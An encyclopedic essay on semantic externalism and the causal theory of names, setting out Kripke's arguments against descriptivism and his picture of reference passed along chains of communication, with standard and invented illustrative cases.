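# Semantic externalism and the causal theory of names

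## What fixes the meaning of a word: the question and its terms

In the philosophy of language and mind, semantic externalism is the view that what a person's words and thoughts are about depends partly on things outside her, such as the objects she has encountered, the people she learned her words from, and what her surroundings contain. Internalists hold that what goes on inside a person is enough to fix what she means.

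Suppose two women live in distant towns and are exact copies of each other, down to the cells in their brains. Each goes to a dentist named Weber. The dentists look and act alike, but they are different men. On Monday morning each woman says "Weber is on holiday". One dentist is on holiday and the other is at work. So one woman has said something true and the other something false, even though they used the same sentence and nothing in their heads differs.

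The two women may have meant the same thing by "Weber", with one meaning that applies to different men in different towns, much as "I am tired" keeps its meaning whoever says it. Or each woman's "Weber" may mean what it does because of the man she has dealt with, and the two names only sound alike. Philosophers have argued over cases like this since the early 1970s, when Saul Kripke, Keith Donnellan and Hilary Putnam attacked the prevailing account of names and words for kinds of things.

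### Words, thoughts and what they are about

Reference is the relation between a word, as someone uses it, and the thing it stands for. That thing is the word's referent or, if the word is a name, its bearer. A general term such as "dentist" instead has an extension, the set of all the things it is true of. What people ordinarily call meaning includes more than extension. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" are true of roughly the same animals, but they aren't synonyms.

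A mental representation is a state in a thinker's mind or brain that stands for something, such as the woman's memory of her dentist or her belief that he is away. Its content is what it is about and what it represents that thing as being or doing. Its vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, presumably some pattern of neural activity. In a printed sentence, the ink is the vehicle and the claim a reader takes from it is the content. The dentist case stipulates that the vehicles in the two heads are exactly alike, and the question is whether the contents are alike too.

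It is easy to confuse the question of what a word means with the question of what gives it that meaning. The name "Weber" might mean just the man, or it might mean a description such as "the dentist on Mill Street". Whichever it means, it might do so because of the speaker's psychology, how people use the name, or causal links between speakers and the man. In *Semantic Externalism and Psychological Externalism*, Wikforss follows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in separating descriptive semantics, an account of what words mean, from foundational semantics, an account of the facts that give them those meanings. Externalism in its most familiar form belongs to foundational semantics. Some philosophers, among them Gareth Evans and John McDowell, also hold that certain words have meanings that could not exist without the object in question. That is a claim in descriptive semantics, and one can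 accept externalism without it.

The word "determine" causes much of the confusion. If a woman believes that water is wet, her belief already contains a concept with an extension, so in one sense her state of mind determines what her word "water" is true of. An externalist can agree, if she thinks concepts depend on the surroundings as much as words do. But this doesn't explain how the concept came to be about water, which is what determines the extension in the other sense. Wikforss finds a slide between these two senses in Tyler Burge, the philosopher who did most to extend externalism from words to thoughts.

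### The internal picture

Externalists argue against descriptivism, the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description, or cluster of descriptions, that the speaker associates with it.

The picture goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who in 1892 distinguished a name's reference from its sense, the way the name presents its bearer. "Hesperus" named Venus as seen in the evening and "Phosphorus" named it as seen in the morning, so the two names share a reference but differ in sense. Frege did not think senses were private items in anyone's head. The picture becomes internal if we add the assumption that a thinker's own state of mind settles which sense she grasps, and the sense then settles what her word refers to. Scholars disagree about whether Frege took senses to be descriptions. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, thinks it unclear whether Frege or Bertrand Russell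 held exactly the theory that later critics defined, but adds that many of their followers did. Kripke replied to the historians that the theory needed rebutting whether or not it was Frege's.

Russell's version is the most explicit. Ordinary proper names, as Kemp, in *Russellian Semantics*, puts it, are for Russell definite descriptions in disguise, and Russell had a theory of how such descriptions work. "The F is G" amounts to the claim that there is exactly one F and that it is G:

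∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

If "Weber" is short for "the dentist on Mill Street", then "Weber is on holiday" means that Mill Street has exactly one dentist and that this dentist is on holiday. The man himself is not part of the claim. Russell reserved genuine names for things a person is directly acquainted with, namely present sense-data, such as colours and sounds, and possibly the self. We know everything else by description. *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description* opens with an example of this: one can know that the candidate with the most votes will win without knowing who that is. Most of us can think of Bismarck only by description. Russell held that even then our description has to lead back to something we are directly acquainted with, usually testimony that we heard or read.

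By the 1950s, tying a name to a single description seemed too strict. John Searle in 1958 and Peter Strawson in 1959 proposed a cluster of descriptions instead. On their view, "Aristotle" refers to whoever satisfies enough of the things a speaker believes about Aristotle, such as that he studied under Plato, taught Alexander, and founded logic. No single belief is essential, so a speaker can be wrong about some of them and still refer to the right man. This quickly became the standard view, and it still was when Kripke and Donnellan began their attack.

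Descriptivism is appealing partly because it avoids two problems with an older view, associated with John Stuart Mill, that a name means nothing but its bearer. If Mill is right, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" should mean the same as "Hesperus is Hesperus". But the first sentence reports a discovery, while the second can be known without observation. Replacing the names with descriptions explains the difference, since it is news that the bright body in the evening sky is the bright body in the morning sky. The second problem is names without bearers. There was probably no Odysseus, so on Mill's view "Odysseus" should be meaningless, yet readers of Homer understand it. On Russell's analysis, a sentence about Odysseus makes the general claim that exactly one man did certain things, which is easy to understand even though it may be false. Descriptivism also offers a natural theory of understanding,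 on which to understand a name is to know the description that goes with it.

These are real successes, and an externalist who gives up descriptions must explain the same facts another way. Kripke noticed that one could adopt a weaker theory, on which the description picks out the name's bearer but does not give the name's meaning. As Raatikainen points out, it is no longer clear that this weaker theory solves the puzzles about identity that made descriptions attractive. Kripke argued that the familiar versions fail even in this weaker form, because people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about, or someone about whom most of their beliefs are false.

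### The duplicate test

According to Gertler's *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate* (2012), internalism is standardly the claim that the contents of thoughts always supervene on properties intrinsic to the thinker, and externalism is the claim that they do not always do so. "Supervene" means that there can be no difference in content without some difference in those intrinsic properties. So if internalism is true, any two possible thinkers who are alike, molecule for molecule, must have thoughts with the same contents. A single possible pair whose contents differ would refute it. The most famous attempt to supply such a pair is Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers that looks like water has a different chemistry.

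The example of the two women and their dentists does not settle the matter by itself. An internalist can grant that the women refer to different men and explain the difference by a description they share, "my dentist", in which "my" refers to whichever woman is speaking. On this reply, the women share narrow content, the content that any two internal duplicates must share. The argument then depends on whether every word works like "my", and on whether narrow content should count as what people mean.

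Externalism is also a stronger claim than the truism that the world affects our minds. Everyone agrees that a woman who had never met Weber would have a slightly different brain. Externalists claim that contents depend "in a constitutive manner" on external things, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* puts it. The content may therefore change with the surroundings or the history even if the brain stays the same. Externalists don't deny that internal facts matter too, so Wikforss prefers to state the view positively, as the thesis that meaning depends on external and internal facts together.

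Davidson's 1987 essay *Knowing One's Own Mind* describes an extreme case of a duplicate. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is nearby, while the tree turns by coincidence into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks home, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English and seems to write philosophy. In Davidson's view, it means nothing by its sounds and has no thoughts, because it never learned a word from anything or anyone. With time, it could acquire a history that would change this. Davidson's conclusion is hard to accept, and externalism does not require it. An externalist can think that the replica has thoughts of some kind and still doubt that it is thinking of Davidson's friends, whom it has never met.

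It is hard to say what counts as inside the thinker. If the boundary is the skin and only physical properties count, then Descartes, the standard example of an internalist, counts as an externalist, because he thought that the contents of a mind did not depend on the physical body at all. Katalin Farkas raised a further problem with two patients in 1750 whose diseases have the same symptoms and the same name, "meningitis", but are caused by different bacteria. The case has the structure of Twin Earth, yet the relevant difference lies inside the patients' heads. Gertler reviews several ways of drawing the line, finds that each misclassifies somebody, and concludes that there is no single thesis for the two sides to dispute. That seems too pessimistic for names of other people, since another person is outside the thinker on any sensible way of drawing the line.

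### Sunburn and notebooks

Externalism allows thoughts to be in the head, though Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" can easily suggest otherwise. Davidson explained this by comparing thoughts to sunburn. Two people may have skin in exactly the same condition, but only the one whose condition was caused by the sun is sunburned. The sunburn is still a condition of the skin. In the same way, a belief may be a state of the brain, even though it counts as a belief about Weber only because of the believer's past dealings with Weber.

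Burge drew a different conclusion from the same sort of case. He argued that a thought with a different content would be a different thought, whereas the brain event that goes with it could have occurred just as it did in other surroundings, where the content would have been different. He concluded that the thought and the brain event are not the same thing. Davidson accepted the premise about thoughts. But he pointed out that the brain events in two duplicates are separate events with different causes, however alike they are, and held that Burge would need much stronger assumptions about what is essential to an event. Both positions are compatible with externalism, because both allow that physical duplicates can differ in what they think.

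Davidson also discussed a limit of the comparison. A doctor who could examine only the skin would be unable to say whether it was sunburned. But Davidson thought that a woman who can look only into her own mind can still say which Weber she is thinking of, because people do not find out what they think by inspecting objects in their minds.

Externalism about content is also distinct from the thesis of the extended mind, which concerns vehicles, the things that carry content. Supporters of the extended mind say that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if she relies on it as other people rely on their brains. On that view, some vehicles are outside the skin. The two theses are logically independent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, and philosophers who hold one often reject the other. One can believe that every vehicle is a brain state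 whose content depends on the world, which is roughly the position in the sunburn comparison.

### How philosophers divide

The PhilPapers Survey, an online poll of professional philosophers, asked about externalism and internalism about mental content in 2009 and 2020. In 2020, 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey. Of those who answered this question, 58% accepted or leaned towards externalism and 26% internalism, and respondents could endorse both. Support for each view changed little between the two surveys, with externalism going from 51% to 50% and internalism from 20% to 18%. These figures differ from the 2020 results above because the organisers based the comparison on a narrower group of departments, excluded people who endorsed both views, and included those who skipped the question in the total.

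On the theory of reference, a question first asked in 2020, 46% favoured a causal theory and 22% a descriptive one. On proper names, respondents were almost evenly split, with 39% siding with Mill and 36% with Frege. A philosopher can consistently think that causal links fix what a name refers to and doubt that the bearer is all the name means. Philosophers of language leaned further towards Mill. Among respondents who chose a side on names, 40% of philosophers of language sided with Frege, compared with 52% of everyone else. If Gertler is right about the labels, philosophers who chose the same answer on mental content may have had rather different theses in mind.

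## Kripke's case against names as disguised descriptions

*Naming and Necessity* (Kripke 1980) is a transcript of three lectures that Kripke gave at Princeton in January 1970 without a written text or notes. He stated the cluster theory of Searle and Strawson more precisely than its supporters had, as six theses and a condition, and then argued that all but one of the theses were false.

### The six theses

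Take a speaker who uses the name "Aristotle". In plain words, the theory claims that:

1. The name comes with a cluster of properties, namely those the speaker believes Aristotle to have.
2. The speaker believes that one of these properties, or several together, single out one individual.
3. If one thing has most of the properties, or enough of the important ones, the name refers to that thing.
4. If no single thing does, the name refers to nothing.
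5. The speaker knows a priori, that is, without relying on experience, that if Aristotle existed, he had most of the properties.
6. It is a necessary truth that if Aristotle existed, he had most of the properties. Things could not have gone otherwise.

Kripke accepts thesis 1 because it only defines the cluster. He compares theses 3 and 4 to a vote among the properties that determines the name's bearer. The votes can be weighted, as they are among a company's shareholders, and some properties may have no vote at all. Kripke was surprised that Strawson had given every property equal weight. Thesis 6 is optional because the weaker theory, on which the cluster only picks out the bearer, does not need it.

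The noncircularity condition says that the properties used to pick out a name's referent must not depend on facts about what the name refers to, unless that dependence can be eliminated. Kripke's example of a violation is William Kneale's proposal that "Socrates" means "the individual called 'Socrates'". Kneale argued for this on the grounds that nobody learns anything from being told that Socrates was called "Socrates". But if this means that the ancient Greeks called him that, it is informative and might be false. The prophet Isaiah, for example, would not have recognised the name "Isaiah". If it means only that we call him that, it is trivial, but so is the remark that horses are called "horses", and no one concludes that "horse" means "thing called a horse". The proposal also doesn't explain reference, since a man who decides to use "Glunk" for whoever he calls "Glunk" has not named anybody.

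### The modal argument

Searle had allowed that Aristotle might never have gone into teaching, but suggested that he must have had at least one of the properties people commonly attribute to him. Kripke replied that even this is too strong, because Aristotle might have done none of the things he is known for. The argument against thesis 6 runs as follows:

1. If "Aristotle" means "whoever has most of the properties in the cluster", then Aristotle could not have existed without having most of them.
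2. Aristotle could have existed without having most of them. He might, for example, never have taken up philosophy.
3. So "Aristotle" does not mean that.

The second premise depends on how we use names when we talk about what might have happened. Kripke called an expression a rigid designator if it stands for the same thing in every possible situation we describe with it, leaving aside situations in which the thing does not exist. "The US President in 1970" is not rigid. It stands for Richard Nixon, but it would have stood for Hubert Humphrey if he had won the election. "Nixon" is rigid because no one else could have been Nixon, even though Nixon could have lost.

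Nixon might have had a different name, but this is no objection to the claim that "Nixon" is a rigid designator. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* explains, rigidity concerns how we use the name, not how people in the imagined situation would use it. When we describe a situation in which Nixon's parents called him something else, we still use "Nixon" to refer to him.

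Some philosophers thought that to talk about Nixon in other possible situations, we need a test for identifying which person there is Nixon. Since he might have differed in almost every respect, such a test would be hard to find. Kripke thought this demand was confused, and compared possible situations to the thirty-six ways a pair of dice can fall. We don't need a test to tell which die is A in the outcome where die A shows six and die B shows five, because we specified the outcome in terms of those dice. Likewise, we can suppose that Nixon lost, and we are then talking about Nixon.

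The modal argument refutes a theory of meaning, but a description could still settle what a name refers to. Suppose that someone defines the metre as the length of a certain stick at a certain time. If the stick had been heated, it would have been longer than one metre at that time. So "one metre" does not mean "the length of the stick", even though that description settles which length the phrase stands for. Kripke says something similar about Neptune. If the astronomer Le Verrier named the planet before anyone had seen it, he did so by describing it as the cause of disturbances in the orbits of other planets. Yet Neptune might have been knocked off its course a million years earlier and caused no such disturbances. Kripke recalls that in the early 1960s he was probably satisfied, for a moment, with the view that descriptions also settle what ordinary names refer to without giving their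 meaning.

### Wide scope and "actual" descriptions

Descriptivists have tried to answer the modal argument without giving up the claim that descriptions give names their meanings. One answer starts from an ambiguity. "The teacher of Alexander might not have taught Alexander" has a reading on which it is absurd and another on which it is true. With T for "taught Alexander" and ◇ for "it might have been the case that", the absurd reading is:

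◇∃x (Tx ∧ ∀y (Ty → y = x) ∧ ¬Tx)

This describes a possible situation in which exactly one person teaches Alexander and does not teach him. On the true reading, the description stands outside the "might", which logicians express by saying that it takes wide scope:

∃x (Tx ∧ ∀y (Ty → y = x) ∧ ◇¬Tx)

If names are descriptions that always take wide scope, and "Aristotle" means "the teacher of Alexander", then "Aristotle might not have taught Alexander" means that one person did teach Alexander and that he might not have. The sentence comes out true, as it should.

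Kripke objected that names are also rigid in sentences that contain no "might". "Aristotle was fond of dogs" has no modal operator that a description could take scope over, but we can still ask in which possible situations it would be true. If the name meant "the last great philosopher of antiquity", the sentence would be true in a situation where someone else was the last great philosopher of antiquity and liked dogs, whatever Aristotle felt about them. That seems plainly wrong. Kripke added that we can say of the sentence that what it expresses might have been the case. The name still occurs in a sentence with no modal operator, and the truth of our claim still depends only on whether Aristotle might have been fond of dogs.

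The other answer builds rigidity into the description. "The person who actually taught Alexander" picks out whoever taught Alexander in our world, even when we use it to talk about other possibilities. Soames, in *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*, grants that this would save the theory if the modal argument were its only problem, but he objects that it gets beliefs wrong. If history had gone a little differently, a man called Bill might still have believed that Aristotle was fond of dogs. He could have believed this without having any belief about our world, which for him would have been one of countless unrealised possibilities. But on the proposed analysis, his belief would have to be about the person who taught Alexander in our world. So the name and the "actual" description do not mean the same thing.

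David Kaplan's operator "dthat" turns a description into a term whose content is just the object described. This avoids the problem about Bill but brings back the puzzle about "Hesperus is Phosphorus". Soames points out that the wish to avoid that puzzle was the main historical motive for descriptivism.

Even if one of these answers worked, it would change only what a name stands for when we talk about other possibilities, not whom it picks out in the actual world. If a speaker's description fits the wrong man, then "the person who actually did it" fits him too.

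### What the speaker knows a priori

Thesis 5 does not mention necessity, so it survives the modal argument. Kripke tested it on the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, roughly the result that no formal system can prove all the truths of arithmetic and nothing false. Many people have heard nothing else about him. The epistemic argument is:

1. If the description "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" settles whom a speaker's "Gödel" refers to, then she knows a priori that Gödel, if he existed, proved it.
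2. She does not know this a priori. She learned it from a book or a teacher, and new evidence could show that it is false.
3. So the description does not settle whom her "Gödel" refers to.

Le Verrier introduced the name "Neptune" by a description, so before anyone saw the planet, he could know without further research that if a single planet was causing the disturbances in Uranus's orbit, it was Neptune. We know nothing of this kind about Gödel or Moses. Wittgenstein had suggested that "Moses did not exist" might mean that no one did what the Bible says Moses did. But a scholar could conclude that the biblical story was largely false and that Moses nevertheless existed, without seeming to contradict herself.

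The first premise is easier to resist. It assumes that if a description settles the reference of a speaker's name, she can discover this by reflection. But her brain might store a description and use it to pick out a person without her being able to tell. Someone who believes this can give up thesis 5 and still hold that an inner representation selects the referent. Holton (2005), in *Naming & Necessity, Lecture Two*, uses the argument against the view that descriptions fix reference, while Raatikainen thinks that, like the modal argument, it only makes sense against descriptivism as a theory of meaning.

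### Ignorance and error

To find out whether something in the speaker's mind selects the referent, one has to look at cases in which it would select the wrong thing or nothing at all, and ask whether the speaker still refers to the right one. This is how the argument from ignorance and error proceeds:

1. If the descriptions that a speaker associates with a name select its referent, then she refers to no one when they fit no one in particular, and to somebody else when they fit somebody else.
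2. Speakers whose descriptions fit no one in particular, or fit somebody else, often refer to the name's real bearer all the same.
3. So the descriptions do not select the referent.

Unlike the modal and epistemic arguments, this argument bears directly on the internal picture of reference, because neither of its premises concerns other possible situations or what a speaker can know by reflection.

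Kripke's case of ignorance concerns Richard Feynman. A man in the street who has heard of Feynman may be able to say only that Feynman is "a physicist or something", and he might say the same of another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. He does not believe that this description fits only one person, so thesis 2 is false of him, and his beliefs do not single anyone out. Yet he still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, since he can use it to ask a friend what Feynman discovered.

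Other speakers can identify someone only through circular descriptions. They know Einstein as the man who discovered the theory of relativity, and the theory of relativity as Einstein's theory. Or they know of Cicero only that he denounced Catiline, and of Catiline only that Cicero denounced him, which leaves them knowing just that one Roman denounced another. Soames argues that such circles are common because most of the descriptions people offer contain further names. He calls the hope that purely descriptive information could fix what all these names refer to "an unsupported article of faith".

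Kripke argues against thesis 3 with cases in which speakers have false beliefs about the person they name. In his most famous example, an unknown man named Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and everyone credited Gödel with the proof. If a speaker can state the theorem and believes that Gödel proved it, but knows nothing else about him, only Schmidt fits her description. Thesis 3 therefore implies that she is talking about Schmidt when she says "Gödel". Kripke thinks that she is talking about Gödel and that her belief about him is false.

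The story is fiction, but Kripke also had a real example. Many people know the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms, which characterise the natural numbers. The German mathematician Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and Peano credited him in a footnote that most readers have overlooked. If thesis 3 were true, people whose only belief about Peano is that he discovered the axioms would be referring to Dedekind when they used Peano's name. Their sentence "Peano discovered the axioms" would be trivially true, not mistaken.

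Keith Donnellan independently reached the same conclusion. In *Proper names and identifying descriptions*, Donnellan (1970) acknowledges that Kripke holds a very similar position, and that one of the paper's counterexamples may have come from Kripke at second hand. One of Donnellan's own cases is Thales, whom students know as the early Greek philosopher who held that all is water. In Soames's version, the famous philosopher held a different view, which his contemporaries misunderstood, while an unknown hermit did think that all is water. When a student talks about Thales, she surely means the misunderstood philosopher and not the hermit, with whom she has no connection.

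Jonah is the counterexample to thesis 4, on which a name refers to nothing if the vote produces no winner. According to the biblical scholarship that Kripke cites, Jonah was a real prophet, but the story of the fish and the mission to Nineveh is legend. If so, nobody did the things that most people associate with the name. The remaining description, that he was a Hebrew prophet, is true of many others. Adding that he was called "Jonah" does not help, since Hebrew has no "J" sound and his own people may have known him by quite a different name. Even if the scholars are wrong about the history, their claim makes sense, which it would not if thesis 4 were true.

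The argument depends on its second premise, which is supported only by judgements about cases. Kripke regarded intuitions as very strong evidence in philosophy, but experimenters have since found that people disagree about the Gödel story. The Peano case is harder to dismiss because historians regularly correct such mistakes, and they and their readers assume the corrections are about the person named.

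Some philosophers who accepted these cases replied that names also have a second use, in which they refer to whoever fits the description. A reader who asks why Gödel used a certain technique in the proof seems to be asking about whoever wrote it, who would be Schmidt if the Schmidt story were true. Kripke answered by distinguishing what a name refers to from what a speaker has in mind. Two people who see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones may say "Jones is raking the leaves". In a sense they are talking about Smith, but "Jones" has not become a name for Smith, and they would take the remark back if they learned who he was. Soames agrees that "Gödel" can seem to refer to Schmidt in some conversations, but does not think this damages Kripke's account.

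### Better descriptions

All these examples rest on the assumption that speakers identify people by their famous deeds, so a descriptivist may look for descriptions of another kind. "The man who published the proof" fails if we change the story slightly so that someone else published it, and many speakers have no idea whether anyone did. A more promising candidate is "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof", which picks out Gödel even if Schmidt did the work.

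One of Kripke's objections adapts the case of Peano. Suppose most people have learned the truth and credit Dedekind with the axioms, but one speaker has not. The description "the man commonly credited with the axioms" then picks out Dedekind, yet this speaker still has a false belief about Peano. Relying on experts instead would not help much because, as Soames points out, mathematics is a large field and most mathematicians may not know where the axioms came from.

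The second objection is that the proposal is circular. To attribute the proof to Gödel, people have to say or think that Gödel proved it, so their name "Gödel" must already refer to him. If everyone uses the name to mean the man to whom everyone attributes the proof, they are attributing it to whomever they attribute it to, which doesn't determine who that is. One speaker could rely on other people's attributions, but only if some of those people refer to Gödel in a different way.

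Donnellan's earlier work on descriptions suggested another way to repair the description theory. A woman at a party who says "the man drinking champagne is happy" may refer to a man whose glass contains water. Perhaps "Gödel" abbreviates a description used in this way, and so refers to Gödel even if he did not prove the theorem. Kripke doubted Donnellan's account of such uses, but thought the repair would fail even if the account was right. Once the woman learns about the water, she stops calling him the man drinking champagne. If we discovered the fraud, we would stop calling Gödel the man who proved the theorem, but we would go on calling him "Gödel".

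In a footnote to his 1959 book, Strawson allowed a speaker to identify someone as the person another speaker refers to, provided that the other speaker can identify that person independently. So she might mean by "Gödel" the man Joe believes to have proved the theorem. Joe might in turn rely on Harry, but the borrowing has to end with someone who can identify Gödel without it. Kripke thought Strawson had a good insight in seeing that speakers depend on one another, and in his own account they also take over names from each other. But Strawson made the borrowing part of the description, so the speaker must know whom she is borrowing from. Usually she has no idea whom Joe relied on or whether Joe's source leads back to her, and often she does not remember who she heard the name from.

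A speaker may also misremember where she got a name. Suppose that a man picked up the name "Cicero" from Smith and others, who use it for the Roman orator. Years later he believes that he got it from Jones, who has never heard of any ancient orators and uses "Cicero" for a German spy. Strawson's proposal implies that the man's "Cicero" refers to whoever Jones calls by that name, so he is now talking about the spy. Kripke holds that he is still talking about the orator, because he got the name from Smith, whatever he now believes.

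## Baptism and the chain of communication

A man who misremembers where he got the name "Cicero" still refers to the orator because of how the name actually reached him. Kripke built his positive account of names on this idea. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker along a chain. A man who overhears the name in a market years later can use it to refer to the person the parents named, even if he knows almost nothing about that person and has forgotten who he heard the name from.

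Kripke contrasted this account with the picture behind descriptivism, on which each speaker decides alone whom a name will stand for. He allowed that a person can do this. Someone who resolves to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and sticks to it, refers to Schmidt if Schmidt wrote the proof. But most of us don't use names that way. Speaks (2018), in *Kripke's alternative picture of reference*, divides the account into how a name first gets its bearer and how it keeps that bearer. He adds that the account explains reference by social facts about a community, whereas descriptivists appealed to the psychology of individual speakers.

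### Baptism

The simplest baptism is by pointing, as when an astronomer points at a star and says that it is to be called Alpha Centauri. A baptizer can also use a description. In Kripke's example, the London police used "Jack the Ripper" to name the man, whoever he was, who had committed all or most of a series of murders. If Le Verrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he also baptized it by description.

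In both cases the description picks out the bearer without giving the name's meaning. A detective who wonders what Jack the Ripper would have done with his life if he had never killed anyone is wondering about a particular man. The police, as the baptizers, knew without further investigation that if one man had committed the murders, he was Jack the Ripper, even though that man need not have committed them.

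Gareth Evans, a critic of Kripke's account, gave descriptions a larger role in such cases. According to Sainsbury's *Names in free logical truth theory*, Evans thought that the description constitutes the content of such a name, at least in its early stages. On this view, the name can be intelligible without a bearer, as "Jack the Ripper" would have been if several unconnected people had committed the murders. Michael Devitt, who heard an early version of Kripke's lectures as a student in 1967 and later developed his own causal theory, also treats these names separately. In *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, he doubts that "Jack the Ripper" is a rigid designator.

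Baptisms by description are unusual, because people mostly name things they have met and can point to. Kripke noticed that this is awkward for descriptivism. The theory was attractive because it seemed to explain how we can name famous people who died long ago and whom no living person has met, but it gets these names wrong and works best for the person who introduces a name. Kripke also granted that some names have no identifiable baptism, but he did not think this would change the picture radically.

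### Passing a name on

Most people learn names while being told something else. Kamp (2022), in *The Links of Causal Chains*, describes what happens when a woman says "I read a short story by Gogol" to someone who has never heard of Gogol. To understand her, the hearer has to form a mental representation labeled "Gogol". Its only tie to Gogol is a record that the speaker has just referred to someone by that name. Kamp calls such a record a vicarious anchor, as opposed to the perceptual anchor the hearer would have if he had seen Gogol. It guarantees that his representation stands for the same person as hers. Texts work in the same way. A student can acquire the name "Lavoisier" while reading that Lavoisier gave the first proof that combustion involves the binding of oxygen.

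According to Kripke, someone who picks up a name has to intend, "when he learns it", that his own uses will stand for the same thing as those of the speaker he got it from. Readers have often overlooked the words "when he learns it". John Searle, and Michael Dummett before him, took Kripke to require such an intention every time a speaker uses the name. On that reading, a woman who says "Gogol" means the person referred to by whoever taught her the name. Devitt objects that she would then need to know something about her source, a requirement Kripke had criticised in Strawson. In Devitt's view, the intention matters only when she learns the name. Afterwards she has an ability to use it, and the history of that ability determines whom she refers to, even if she no longer knows that she got the name from anyone. So she can borrow the name's reference without deferring to other people about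 what it applies to.

According to Kamp, most of us are at the end of many chains for a familiar name, because we acquire another link each time we understand someone else's use of it. A music lover may hear Mozart's name from countless people and then read the biography by Nissen, the second husband of Mozart's widow Constanze. Nissen did not know Mozart, but Constanze knew Mozart's father, who was surely present when the boy got his name, so that chain has only three links. For some figures of antiquity, every chain passes through one manuscript that scholars rediscovered after centuries of neglect. Kamp sees no good reason to pick one of a speaker's chains as the explanation of her command of a name.

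### A name traced through five speakers

Sider, in *Kripke's Theory of Reference*, condenses the account into a condition on chains. A use of a name refers to an object if and only if it is the last in a series of properly linked uses that began with a baptism of that object. We can put much the same idea as a recursive rule, that is, a rule that settles each case by going back to an earlier one:

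1. A use of a name that belongs to a baptism of x refers to x.
2. If a speaker takes over a name from a use that refers to x, and intends to keep its reference, then her own uses of the name refer to x.
3. A use refers to x only if it does so by clause 1 or clause 2.

Here is how the rule applies to an invented name, "Teska Holm":

1. In 1790 a mother in a fishing village holds up her daughter and says that the girl is to be Teska Holm.
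2. A neighbour picks up the name from the mother and watches Teska grow up.
3. The neighbour writes to a pastor in another parish that Teska has rowed out to a wreck and saved two sailors. The pastor, who never meets her, records this in his chronicle.
4. A historian finds the chronicle in 1950 and gives a lecture about Teska Holm.
5. A student at the back, only half listening, comes away with the belief that Teska Holm was a sea captain who drowned two of his men.

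That evening the student says "Teska Holm was a brute". He got the name from the historian, who got it from the pastor, who got it from the neighbour, who got it from the mother. By clause 1 the mother referred to her daughter, so by clause 2 everyone later in the chain did too, including the student. He has therefore said something false about a brave woman, although every belief he has about her is false. There may have been a captain on that coast who drowned two of his men and fits the student's beliefs perfectly, but the student does not refer to him, because the chain does not lead back to him.

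An exact duplicate of the student could have attended a lecture in which the same name traced back to a different baby. When the duplicate used the name, he would refer to a different woman, even though nothing in his head was different. Externalists claim that what a name refers to depends on outside facts in this way.

The rule is too strict as it stands, because it allows a name's reference to change only when someone intends the change. "Madagascar" originally referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island by mistake.

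### Chains that do not count

Suppose someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. A causal chain now runs from the French emperor to the owner's use of the name, and on to his friends when they ask after the animal, but none of them is talking about the emperor. The rule gives the right result here because the owner did not intend to keep the reference. He performed a new baptism, and his friends' use of the name traces back to it. But the case also shows that the causal facts about who heard the name from whom are not enough to determine the reference, since someone else could have heard "Napoleon" from the same person at the same moment and gone on to talk about the emperor.

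Kripke was less sure about a case he owed to Richard Miller. A teacher tells his class that George Smith was the first to square the circle. He wants the children to believe that someone did this, so he says the first name that comes into his head, which happens to be his neighbour's. The children may well intend to use the name as their teacher does, so they satisfy the condition that the aardvark's owner fails. Yet it isn't clear that they now have a false belief about the neighbour. If the teacher had instead said that Newton was the first to think that a force pulls things to the earth, they would have acquired a false belief about Newton, even if they had never heard of him.

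One could say that the teacher did not refer to his neighbour at all, so the children had no reference to borrow. But Kripke suspected that even if the teacher did, he might not have passed the reference on, because he was not trying to tell the children about anyone in particular. If so, we need a condition on the speaker's intentions as well as the hearer's.

Kripke said he was offering "a better picture" and not a theory, which would have to state necessary and sufficient conditions for a name to refer to something. He doubted that anyone could state such conditions without mentioning reference. He also admitted to being rather lazy, and conceded that if he stated his own view as six or seven precise theses, they might all turn out false too. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Donnellan also regarded his view as more of a picture than a theory.

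This can look like a double standard, since a single counterexample can't refute a picture. Kripke replied that descriptivism is wrong about how reference works, whereas his own account only lacks detail. He has a point, because the George Smith case is an odd classroom example, while the cases against descriptivism include what most people do when they talk about Cicero or Feynman.

### How much of the chain is causal

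This is usually called the causal theory of names, but its rule also requires the speaker at every link to intend to keep the name's reference. That intention already involves reference, and Kripke acknowledged that his outline takes the notion of such an intention as given. The rule isn't circular, because the reference of each use depends on that of an earlier use, and the series goes back to a baptism. But it doesn't explain reference entirely in other terms.

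Devitt hopes for a more purely causal and less intellectual account of borrowing. Young children are a good reason to want one. Donnellan imagined a child whose parents wake him during a party and introduce him to a man named Tom. Later the child says "Tom is a nice man". He is surely talking about the man he met, although he cannot uniquely describe him and probably isn't thinking about keeping the name's reference. Devitt still has to explain how this child differs from the aardvark's owner. Perhaps a name keeps its reference unless a speaker decides to do something new with it. Speakers would then need an intention to start a chain but not to continue one.

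Baptism by pointing also seems to involve thought. Someone who points at a star is pointing just as much at its near side and at anything else in the same direction. She names the star because that is what she has in mind. Kripke gave no account of how pointing works, and suggested that it might count as a kind of description. Hilary Putnam wrote in 2001 that descriptions play a key role even in externalist theories, because the people who introduce a name use them to identify what they are naming. If Putnam is right, something in a speaker's mind selects the bearer at the start of every chain, much as descriptivists supposed. The student at the history lecture would still depend on other people, because he has no description that fits Teska Holm.

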